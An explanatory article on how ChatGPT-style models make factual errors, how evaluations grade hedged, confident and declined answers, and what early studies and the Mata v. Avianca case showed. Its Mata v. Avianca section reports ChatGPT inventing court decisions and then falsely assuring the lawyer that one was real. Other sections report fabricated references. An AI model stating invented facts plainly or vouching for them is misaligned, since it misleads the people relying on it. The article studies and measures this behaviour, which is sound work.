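# Factual errors in ChatGPT-style models, and how confident wrong answers differ from hedged ones

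## What counts as wrong, hedged and declined

A chat model is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Chat models became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and they have given some false answers from the start. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". A model can get few facts wrong and still give the reader little warning in the wording of its wrong answers.

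Developers make a chat model in two stages. They first train a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, to predict each next word in a huge body of text from the words before it. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and it writes by drawing one word from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers on different tries. OpenAI points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. In the second stage, chat training, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions by training it further on example dialogues and on ratings of its replies by people or other programs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,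 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's post, calls the two stages pretraining and post-training.

### Specific claims and doubtful wording

Someone who calls a chatbot's wrong answer "confident" may mean that it named an exact date, or that it showed no doubt about the date. These are separate properties. The birthday of a little-known person makes a convenient test, and Kalai and colleagues used that of their own first author, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the day and month, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three tries produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Their prompt allowed only a bare date, so the model had no room for an "I think", and its one alternative was to decline. An ordinary user sets no such limit, and a model could then answer in any of four ways:

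| | No doubt in the wording | Doubt in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific claim** | "His birthday is 30 September." | "I think his birthday is 30 September, but I'm not sure." |
| **General claim** | "His birthday is in autumn." | "His birthday may be in autumn." |

"30 September" is an explicit answer, with or without the "I think", because it gives a specific date that anyone with the birth certificate can check. "In autumn" is vaguer and harder to show wrong, since about 90 dates fit it. A blind guess would be right about once in 365 tries for the date and about once in four for the season. "I think", "I'm not sure" and "may be" are hedges, which express doubt about a claim without changing it. A confident answer is one without a hedge, even if little supports it.

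Correctness and hedging both come in degrees. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that the economist Mark Bils's date of birth can be correctly given as "December 1, 1958", "December 1958" or "1958". Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, grade wording on a three-level scale. Answers with "I think" or "might" are hedged, answers with "definitely" are assertive, and the middle level covers plain statements and answers with words such as "likely" and "generally". Their count of unhedged answers therefore includes some with a weak marker of doubt.

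Linguists use the word "hedge" more broadly. *Intuition-Talk*, a philosophy article that discusses hedging in academic prose, distinguishes shields from approximators. A shield qualifies the standing of a claim, for instance how probable it is, while an approximator, such as "sort of", qualifies its content. The "around" in "around the end of September" is an approximator, because it makes the answer less specific without expressing doubt. A count of warnings to the reader should include shields but not approximators.

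Internal confidence is the probability of being right that a researcher can estimate from the model's own probabilities, or from how consistently the model repeats an answer. The detail and wording of an answer don't show what those probabilities were. In December 2023, Yona and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT the question about Bils, and the answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, always with the year 1958. The consistent year suggests high internal confidence in 1958, while the varying days suggest very little confidence in any one of them. All three full dates were wrong but the year was right, so ChatGPT would have been correct every time if it had answered only "1958".

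### How graders sort the answers

A reply to a question with a single right answer can be right, wrong or declined. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions that uses similar grades. A reply is "correct" if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, and "not attempted" if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. The reference answers are fallible, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions have some flaw, such as an ambiguity or two reputable sources that disagree.

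Hedging does not change these grades. One sample question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him but adds that Virgil van Dijk also scored is graded incorrect, even if it hedges the addition with "I think" and "I am not totally sure". A hedged right answer earns the same credit as an unhedged one. SimpleQA results therefore give a model's error rate without showing how many of the errors were hedged. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, acknowledge that their grading of replies as correct, incorrect or abstaining is deliberately simple, and that tests should also handle phrases such as "I would guess".

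Tests differ in how they grade accurate answers that are too general. If a question asks for Bils's full date of birth and the model replies "December 1958", SimpleQA's rule counts the reply as not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, has an extra grade, partially correct, for accurate and nearly complete answers at the wrong level of detail. "December 1958" would probably get that grade. Yona and colleagues would mark it correct but give it a lower score for informativeness.

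Declining, or abstention, covers "I don't know" and also replies that only ask for missing information. The second kind is easy to mislabel. Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the replies both had scored, but they shared a mistake, marking many requests for clarification as wrong answers. After reviewing the labels, the team reclassified 247 of its 1,420 factual replies as abstentions.

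### One hundred questions

An invented example is enough to define the main measures. A model faces 100 factual questions, with these results:

| | No hedge | Hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Wrong** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Declined** | | | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, here 50%. The error rate is the share of all questions it answers wrongly, here 40%. The model declined the remaining 10%. Coverage is the share of questions it attempts, here 90%. Selective risk is the share of attempted questions it gets wrong, here 40 out of 90, or 44%. Coverage times selective risk gives the error rate (0.90 × 0.444 = 0.40). Wei and colleagues report the complement of selective risk, which they call "correct given attempted" and which would be 56% for this model. Sadi and colleagues report selective risk alongside coverage because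 a model that declines every hard question can have a low selective risk while answering very little.

All four measures would stay the same if every hedge in the example were removed, so hedging has to be measured separately. Of the 40 wrong answers, 30 (75%) carry no hedge. A reader would find that 10 of the 15 hedged answers (67%) are wrong, as are 30 of the 75 unhedged ones (40%). These proportions are close to those that Sadi and colleagues measured in five models in 2026. It is easy to confuse the 75% of errors that are unhedged with the 40% of unhedged answers that are errors.

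The hedges in this example carry some information, because hedged answers are wrong more often than the rest. But there are few of them, so a reader who looked up every hedged answer and trusted all the others would catch 10 errors and believe 30. If the model declined to answer wherever it now hedges, its error rate would drop from 40% to 30%, but its accuracy would also drop from 50% to 45%, because five of the hedged answers were right.

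Calibration is how well confidence matches results. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. When the forecast gives a certain chance of rain, it should rain on about that share of days. Researchers can measure a chat model's confidence by asking it to state a percentage, or by repeating a question and counting how often it gives the same answer. Wei and colleagues used both methods, asking each question 100 times for the second.

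Hedges don't include percentages, so we have to add some to the invented example. Suppose the model, when asked, puts 90% confidence on each of its 75 unhedged answers. Only 45 of them (60%) are right, so the model is overconfident by 30 points. Now suppose it instead puts 60% on each of those answers and 33% on each of the 15 hedged ones. It is then perfectly calibrated but still makes 40 errors, 30 of them stated without a hedge. A well-calibrated model can therefore be wrong often, and its calibration doesn't help a reader who sees only the wording of its answers.

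### Competing hallucination rates

Many tests publish a "hallucination rate", but their definitions differ enough to give the same model very different figures. OpenAI uses the term for the error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which draws its questions from a database of linked facts, excludes abstentions from the denominator of one of its two rates, as selective risk does. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all answers that are not fully correct, including declined and partially correct ones. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health-care assistants, similarly counts refusals as incorrect responses and reports the share of incorrect responses that were not refusals.

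Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a stricter use of the word itself. For them only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination, because a hedged one reveals that it may be wrong. Applied to the 100 questions, the four definitions give:

| What goes into the rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unhedged wrong answers, out of all questions | 30 / 100 | 30% |
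| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Wrong answers, out of attempted questions | 40 / 90 | 44% |
| Wrong answers, out of all answers that are not correct | 40 / 50 | 80% |

The 30% is a simplification. Kim and colleagues label questions rather than single replies, and they ask the model 30 paraphrases of each question before labeling it (they recommend about ten to other researchers), so their procedure could sort the same 100 questions somewhat differently. Their stricter usage is also far from established. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but four said that they had done so in their own work.

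The 80% figure measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back when it fails to produce the right one. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and 1 abstention has an error rate of 9% and, by this definition, a hallucination rate of 90%. The choice of measure can even change which of two models ranks higher. A model that gets 20 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 60 has a lower error rate than the model in the example, 20% against 40%, and a lower hallucination rate by the definition of Jackson and colleagues, 25% against 80%. But its selective risk is higher, 50% against 44%, so the answers it does give are less reliable.

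Two tests with the same formula may still give the model different instructions. Jackson and colleagues tell it to answer only if it is confident, while Sadi and colleagues tell it only to answer accurately and concisely. The choice of questions matters at least as much. The question writers for SimpleQA tried each question on OpenAI's own models and kept it only if at least one of four replies was wrong. Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, a SimpleQA error rate cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

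## How often ChatGPT was wrong in its first year

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it warned in its launch post that the program "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and called the problem "challenging" to fix, VentureBeat reported. On the same day, MIT Technology Review (2022) described a demonstration in which OpenAI's John Schulman asked ChatGPT about image generators such as OpenAI's own DALL-E. ChatGPT answered that DALL-E was a GAN, one kind of image generator, when it was a diffusion model, which is another kind. It got this right only after Schulman typed in the correct answer. The magazine pointed out that such corrections depend on a user who can already spot the mistake.

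Within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, had banned answers written with it. The moderators, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2022), wrote that ChatGPT's answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good". They added that the answers were very easy to produce and that many people were posting them without the expertise or willingness to check them. The site's volunteers could not keep up with the thousands of answers posted, because recognizing a bad one often required a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. The moderators described the ban as temporary, and Vice reported that they would penalize users who broke it even if their posts were otherwise acceptable.

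According to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over 'substantially harmful' answers* (2022), the site's moderators considered the number of correct answers from ChatGPT "too low". They gave no figure, but researchers provided one in August 2023.

### Errors per answer

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow. They used the free version, which ran on the GPT-3.5 model, and entered each question's title, text and tags in a new chat. Two of the researchers then checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answer, tutorials and official documentation. They counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence contained an error. In a final trial on 20 answers the two agreed closely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they divided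 the remaining answers between them.

The most common type of error, at 54%, was conceptual, meaning that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. When one user's web page didn't show its file upload button, ChatGPT gave advice about file paths. Factual errors, such as linking to a page that doesn't exist or falsely claiming that a software function solves a problem, made up 36%. Faulty code made up 28% and misused terms 12%, and some answers had several types of error. If these are shares of the incorrect answers, as they seem to be, then about 19% of all answers contained a factual error. That is closer to a hallucination rate than the 52% of answers that were incorrect, although some of the faulty code also relied on functions that ChatGPT had made up.

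ChatGPT did better on popular and older Stack Overflow questions. It gave incorrect answers to 45% of questions in the most viewed tenth of the site and 58% of those in the least viewed tenth. It was wrong on 47% of questions posted before its release and 58% of those posted later. Kabir and colleagues think the model had seen more about the popular and older topics in training.

They also ran a word-counting program on 2,000 other ChatGPT answers and the matching human ones. ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 13% more words from a category associated with confidence and influence. Its use of words of certainty, such as "always", didn't differ significantly. The difference in tone was modest, and because the program didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, the results don't show how many errors were hedged.

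In a follow-up study, 12 programmers judged pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They still failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven blamed ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions. The 39% is a rough figure because 11 of the participants were students and the team recruited everyone by word of mouth, but it is consistent with the moderators' complaint that bad answers looked good.

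### Errors per claim

One wrong sentence was enough to make a programming answer incorrect. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used a finer measure. They split a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check every statement against a chosen source. One of their sample texts, a biography of Mary I of England, calls her the daughter of Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon. Suppose that the model had written "second wife" instead. The sentence could then be split like this:

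| Claim | Does Wikipedia support it? |
|---|---|
| Mary was a daughter of Henry VIII. | Yes |
| Mary was a daughter of Catherine of Aragon. | Yes |
| Catherine was Henry's second wife. | No |

The sentence scores two out of three, or 67%, whereas a strict grader of whole sentences would give it zero. A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported, and a model's FActScore is the average across its biographies, excluding any it declined to write. All claims count equally, as they also do in *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. Omissions don't lower the score. The real sample text includes Mary's loss of her place in the line of succession but not how she got it back, and Min and colleagues still present it as an example of high precision.

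The main test in the FActScore paper gave ChatGPT the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Software split the biographies into claims, freelancers corrected the split, and a second group checked the claims against the English Wikipedia. Where two people checked the same ChatGPT biographies, they agreed on 90% of the labels. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests. The biographies it did write averaged about 35 claims each and had a FActScore of 58%, meaning that Wikipedia supported an average of 58% of the claims in each biography.

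The other 42% of its claims were not necessarily false. The published label counts imply that about 32% of all its claims were unsupported and 10% were irrelevant. For ChatGPT, "irrelevant" mostly meant that a claim depended on an earlier unsupported one, such as a detail about a job the person never held. An unsupported claim may also be true but missing from Wikipedia. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 unsupported claims by Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, and found that the freelancers had mislabeled three.

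ChatGPT's score varied widely around the average, from 80% for the people who appear most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. Claims were less reliable near the end of a biography than near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that early claims tend to cover common information, such as nationality and profession, and that one error leads to others. Web search helped less than one might expect. Perplexity, which uses it, scored 72%, although it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page.

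### Errors per reference

References to published work are easier to check than most claims because a search can usually show whether the cited work exists. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT for short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year college writing, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. Each paper had to cite at least five scholarly sources. They tested both GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 in the first week of April 2023, then searched Google Scholar, library catalogs, publishers' sites and other databases for every work cited. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched an existing work.

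GPT-3.5 produced 222 references, and 55% of them were to works that did not exist. Of the real ones, 43% had a substantive error, such as a wrong year or page number, so roughly three references in four were either invented or wrong in some detail. The invented references looked ordinary because 98% of the nonexistent articles were attributed to real journals. Only one of the 84 papers the two models wrote included a note that its references were samples and did not represent actual sources.

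Six earlier studies that Walters and Wilder collected had found that between 17% and 94% of references were invented. The highest rate came from just 18 references in geography and the lowest from 178 in medicine. Across all six studies, 51% of 732 references were invented.

### Mata v. Avianca

In March 2023, lawyers in a federal case in New York cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel described the events in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), his order penalizing the lawyers. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, saying he had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, an air-travel treaty. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had always practiced in state courts, and his firm's research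 service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue his point. Its response included general background, a caution that the answer to his question depended on the country where the suit was filed, and the conclusion he wanted, but no case citations. The caution was misleading because courts have generally held that the treaty aims at a uniform time limit. Schwartz then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

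Schwartz used the results in a filing of 1 March. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court. LoDuca had read the filing for style but had not checked any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He submitted excerpts that had come from ChatGPT.

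One of the invented decisions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had a docket number, a page reference in the official reports and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court. It began as a suit over the death of George Scaria Varghese but became a complaint by Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. It also cited other decisions that do not exist. Another invented decision, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cited itself as a precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in "Varghese" "gibberish", but Schwartz said the judges' names, detailed facts and authentic-sounding analysis had made the cases seem reliable.

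The same details made the cases easy to disprove. The docket number and page reference belonged to other cases, and the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that the decision was not authentic. But when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. Walters and Wilder cite several other studies in which ChatGPT wrongly confirmed its own references.

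The lawyers admitted in late May that ChatGPT had invented the cases, and eventually acknowledged six fake decisions. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reported that on 22 June Castel ordered Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm to pay $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake decision. Castel penalized the lawyers for acting in bad faith, which included standing by the cases after others had questioned them and making misleading statements to the court. LoDuca, for example, got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for legal research.

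### What GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared it with three earlier versions of ChatGPT on nine internal sets of factual questions designed to be difficult for the models. Each model's score was the share of its answers that graders judged to agree with an ideal human response. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model and improved significantly in every category. OpenAI tested its own product on its own internal questions, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

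OpenAI also used a public test called TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with tempting wrong answers. One question describes a guitarist and rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor, and asks for his surname. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins. GPT-4 still did much better on the test than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI warned that it could be "confidently wrong in its predictions".

Independent results were mixed. In the student papers of Walters and Wilder, GPT-4 invented 18% of its references, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. Of the real references, 24% of GPT-4's had errors, compared with 43% of GPT-3.5's. In total, about 38% of GPT-4's references were invented or had errors, half the rate of GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 also cited nearly twice as many works, so the number of invented references per paper fell less steeply, from about 2.9 to 1.8. Both models invented 70% of the book chapters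 they cited.

Min and colleagues found no such improvement in biographies. When they used an automatic version of their method to score biographies of 500 more people, GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise. GPT-4 declined fewer requests (12% against 16%) and made more claims per biography (61 against 37). If the two models were equally precise, a GPT-4 biography would contain about 1.6 times as many unsupported claims. Even when a model becomes more precise, longer answers can cancel out some of the gain.

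Few users may have noticed any of this in 2023. GPT-4 cost $20 a month, while GPT-3.5 was free and had far more users, which is why Kabir and colleagues chose it.

### Why the rates differ

The main results of 2023 look roughly alike at first glance, but each is a percentage of something different:

| Study | Model | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Programming answers with at least one error | 52% |
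| Min and colleagues | ChatGPT | Claims in biographies that were unsupported or irrelevant | 42% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | References to works that do not exist | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | References to works that do not exist | 18% |

An error rate depends heavily on whether it counts individual claims or whole answers. Suppose a model gets 98% of its claims right and writes biographies of 35 claims each. If its errors are independent, the chance that a biography contains no errors is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49%. Its error rate is therefore 2% per claim but about 51% per biography. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the rate per biography, but the rate per answer will usually still be much higher than the rate per claim. Measured per answer, ChatGPT's biographies were far worse than its programming answers. With 42% of the claims failing the check,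 very few biographies of that length can have been entirely correct.

The choice of questions matters about as much. ChatGPT scored 64 points lower on biographies of the most obscure people than on those of the best-known, a larger gap than between any two rows of the table. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the articles it cited but only 23% of the books. In 2023, Yejin Bang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 23 public datasets covering eight kinds of language task. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research and Perspective Towards the Future* (2023), a review of early work on the model, reports that in their tests it did well at commonsense and causal reasoning but poorly at multi-hop reasoning, where the answer depends on combining several facts. An average over such different tasks depends mostly on how many questions of each kind the researchers include.

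Refusals can also change comparisons between models, because FActScore, like selective risk, leaves them out. ChatGPT scored 58% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42%, but ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If a refusal counts as a score of zero, ChatGPT's lead shrinks from 16 points to 8, so about half of it came from declining more often. Min and colleagues presume that declining raised ChatGPT's precision, so it may well have been an improvement, but one separate from any gain in knowledge. The prompt for the student papers left little room to cite less because it required at least five sources, yet 12 of the 42 papers by GPT-3.5 cited fewer.

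Researchers in 2023 could not derive a typical error rate from these results because none of the studies used a random sample of what people typed into ChatGPT. The programming questions came in similar numbers from the most popular, average and least popular parts of Stack Overflow, and the 183 people were chosen to range from famous to obscure. Someone who asked mostly about well-known subjects would probably have seen a lower error rate than these averages. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that GPT-3.5 was wrong more often than right when users asked it for exact details about little-known people or for scholarly articles to cite.

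OpenAI has since replaced all the models these figures describe. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a later test, found that about 7% of 2,736 medical references were invented, but its prompts and conditions differed too much for a direct comparison with the 2023 figures.

None of the 2023 studies sorted wrong answers into hedged and unhedged ones, so the share of ChatGPT's early errors that came with a warning is unknown. Stack Overflow's moderators, the 12 programmers and Schwartz all described wrong answers that looked right, and only one of 84 student papers included a warning that its references might not be real.

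## How an explicit error differs from a vague or hedged one

A lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* found the invented court decisions convincing enough to file, but they were so specific that the other side could check them, and within two weeks it reported that it could not find most of them. A popular 2023 account of ChatGPT's errors compared chatbots with psychics, and another in 2024 called their output bullshit.

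### Chatbots and cold reading

The web developer Baldur Bjarnason compared chatbots with psychics in his essay *The LLMentalist Effect*, published on 4 July 2023. He attributed many people's belief that chatbots are intelligent to cold reading, a technique psychics use to persuade strangers that they know all about them. The psychologist Ray Hyman, quoted by the website 18Forty, wrote that a client can fit almost any reading to their own life if the psychic makes a plausible case for it.

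Cold reading relies on statements that sound personal but are true of most people, or that the psychic can reinterpret after the client reacts. Bjarnason argued that chatbot replies work the same way. They seem to address the user's situation, but the model has only produced a statistically likely continuation of the user's text, and the user supplies the meaning. Bjarnason had already suggested in May that chat training promotes answers that feel accurate to the people rating them. A year after the essay appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "a fantastic analysis" in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*

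The comparison is much weaker for factual errors. The first three statements below are of kinds that Bjarnason lists as psychics' tricks, and the last two are errors that ChatGPT made in 2023:

| Statement | What would show it wrong? |
|---|---|
| You tend to be hard on yourself. | Very little, because most people agree. |
| You are calm, but you can get very angry if provoked. | Very little, because it covers both possibilities. |
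| You don't play the piano? | Nothing, because the psychic can claim to have expected either reply. |
| Mark Bils was born on 15 August 1958. | His birth certificate |
| An appeals court decided "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". | The court's records |

Bjarnason calls chatbot replies "statistically generic", but that phrase describes how the model produces them, and the replies themselves can be specific. A full date of birth is a generic kind of answer, but any particular date is wrong for almost everyone, so a psychic who made such specific claims would soon lose the audience.

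Chatbot users also differ from a psychic's clients, who know their own lives best and recognize the correct guesses. People usually ask a chatbot for a stranger's birthday because they don't know it, so they have nothing to compare the answer with. Bjarnason thinks the illusion takes hold in longer conversations, and he exempts users who take the first answer and leave, or who only reword their question until they get what they want. Many requests for a date or a name therefore fall outside his theory, which may apply better to advice or to comments on a user's own work.

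Some replies contain both a vague statement and an explicit error. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT first said that it could mean different things in different contexts, a safe statement because it is true of many abbreviations. ChatGPT then wrongly gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. The other two chatbots gave different wrong expansions.

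### Indifference to truth

In June 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater published *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which had more than 400,000 reads when Times Higher Education covered it. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguishes bullshitters from liars, who misrepresent what they believe. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter "may not deceive us, or even intend to do so" about the facts, but hides what he is up to. One of the paper's examples is a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading.

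Hicks and his coauthors define bullshit as anything a speaker says without caring whether it is true. "Hard" bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and "soft" bullshit does not. Their main argument is that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. Without intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have reflect its design, which the three philosophers believe is meant to produce convincing, humanlike text. They are less sure that the output is hard bullshit, because that depends on disputed views about what counts as an intention.

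"ChatGPT is bullshit" objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a failure of perception. ChatGPT perceives nothing, and it produces false answers by the same process as true ones. The paper accepts that, on this view, ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right.

Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the argument has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge distinguishes several philosophical accounts of what it means for a tool to have a function, which matters because Hicks and his coauthors rest much of their case on what ChatGPT is for. Next-word prediction rewards likely text, but developers also use later stages of training to correct errors, so "designed to be convincing" is at best a partial description of a finished chat model. Routledge also argues that talk of bullshit in education undermines efforts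 to reduce the harm from these tools. Wyatt, in *Output first*, a talk on the same debate, proposes setting aside the speaker's attitude and judging models by the quality of their output.

Wyatt's approach is more useful to a reader evaluating an answer. The charge of indifference applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the reader distinguish the year 1958, which ChatGPT repeated consistently and got right, from the days and months, which it changed on each try. Those repeated answers also show that the model's probabilities contained some information about what was true. The charge describes the model's wording more accurately than its probabilities. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models not asked to express doubt used decisive language regardless of their internal confidence. ChatGPT stated the unreliable day as plainly as the reliable year.

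### Precision against truth

A less specific claim is more likely to be true because it rules out less. When someone guesses blindly, the chance of being right rises only in proportion to the precision they give up. A blind guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, and a guess at the season about once in 4. The season guess is about 91 times as likely to be right because it covers about 91 days instead of one.

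A model that knows part of an answer can give a less specific one that is correct and still informative. With Bils, for example, ChatGPT could have given only the year. Yona and colleagues tested how often this would help. They took 12,452 questions with a single detailed answer and used a language model to add less specific ones. When the question was where Fiona Lewis was born, they accepted "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England". They treated answers like "Earth" as trivial, because anyone could give them without knowing who she was.

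Counting coarser answers as correct made little difference at first, because the models rarely gave them. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, matched the most detailed answer on 49.5% of the questions and a coarser one on only 5.6%. It was wrong on the other 44.9%.

Yona and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common, or "I don't know" if they shared nothing meaningful. Three different dates in 1958 would become "1958". On PaLM 2-M, a smaller model, this cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Just allowing the model to say "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount, but it then declined about 20% of the questions and gave correct coarse answers to about 5%. With the combined answers, it declined 7% and gave correct coarse answers to 20%.

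The benefit was largest for obscure subjects. The share of fully detailed correct answers fell steeply as subjects became less popular, while the share correct at any level of detail leveled off. The models apparently had coarse information about some people even when they lacked the exact details. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, though. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, but would be much less likely to guess the city.

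A model can also become accurate by being too vague to help. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, score correct dates by how far they narrow the possibilities:

score = log(1,000 ÷ years left open) ÷ log(1,000 × 365)

Under this formula, an answer that only narrows the date to the right 1,000-year range scores 0, the right century scores 0.18, the right year 0.54, and the exact day 1. Declining to answer also scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 however specific it is. Someone certain of the year should add a month and day only if they are at least 77% sure of them, because a correct day raises the score by 0.46 and a wrong one lowers it by 1.54.

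Ellinger and Groh tried this on the birth and death dates of famous people. LFM2.5-1.2B, the smallest of their four models, got 14% of the dates right. When they cut its answers down to the century, its accuracy rose to 87%, but its average score was only 0.03. Ministral 3 3B, a somewhat larger model, did best when its answers were cut down to the year. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 75% and its average score from −0.24 to 0.15, so many of its wrong dates had the right year.

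They also trained the models to choose the level of detail themselves. They sampled 20 answers to each question, found the most detailed value that at least 16 of them shared, and trained the model to give that value. After this training, Ministral's accuracy on dates was 70%, slightly lower than with every date cut to the year, but its average score doubled to 0.30 because it kept more of the details it had right. Because the method checks only whether the answers agree, a model that repeats the same false date 16 times out of 20 will learn to state it.

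### Easier to find, worse to believe

Specific errors, such as the false docket number in "Varghese", are easier to find. A vague claim that courts often pause filing deadlines during a bankruptcy would have been much harder to refute, because a defender could argue about what "often" means.

Graders also have difficulty with vague claims. Kalai and colleagues write that responses with several vague claims make hallucination harder to define and measure, and they avoid the problem in their mathematical analysis by classifying every response as valid or erroneous. Even levels of detail are hard to compare. When two people compared the detail in 200 pairs of answers for Ellinger and Groh, ignoring correctness, they agreed on 68% of the pairs. Most factual tests therefore ask for names, dates and numbers, and they probably catch a larger share of explicit errors than of vague ones.

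An explicit error is easier to find than a vague one, but only if someone checks. If nobody does, it does more damage because people can act on it. ChatGPT's first reply to the lawyer Steven Schwartz was general and misleading, but it gave him no precedent to cite. It then invented several decisions that he could cite. Similarly, a patient can act directly on a wrong dose, but most people told to take "a moderate amount" would look for a number.

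### Why a blanket hedge carries no information

Readers can tell from a hedge that an answer may be wrong, but not always which part is in doubt. Ellinger and Groh point out that if a model says Albert Einstein was born "probably March 10, 1879", the reader can't tell whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year. "In 1879, probably in March" is more helpful because it hedges only the month.

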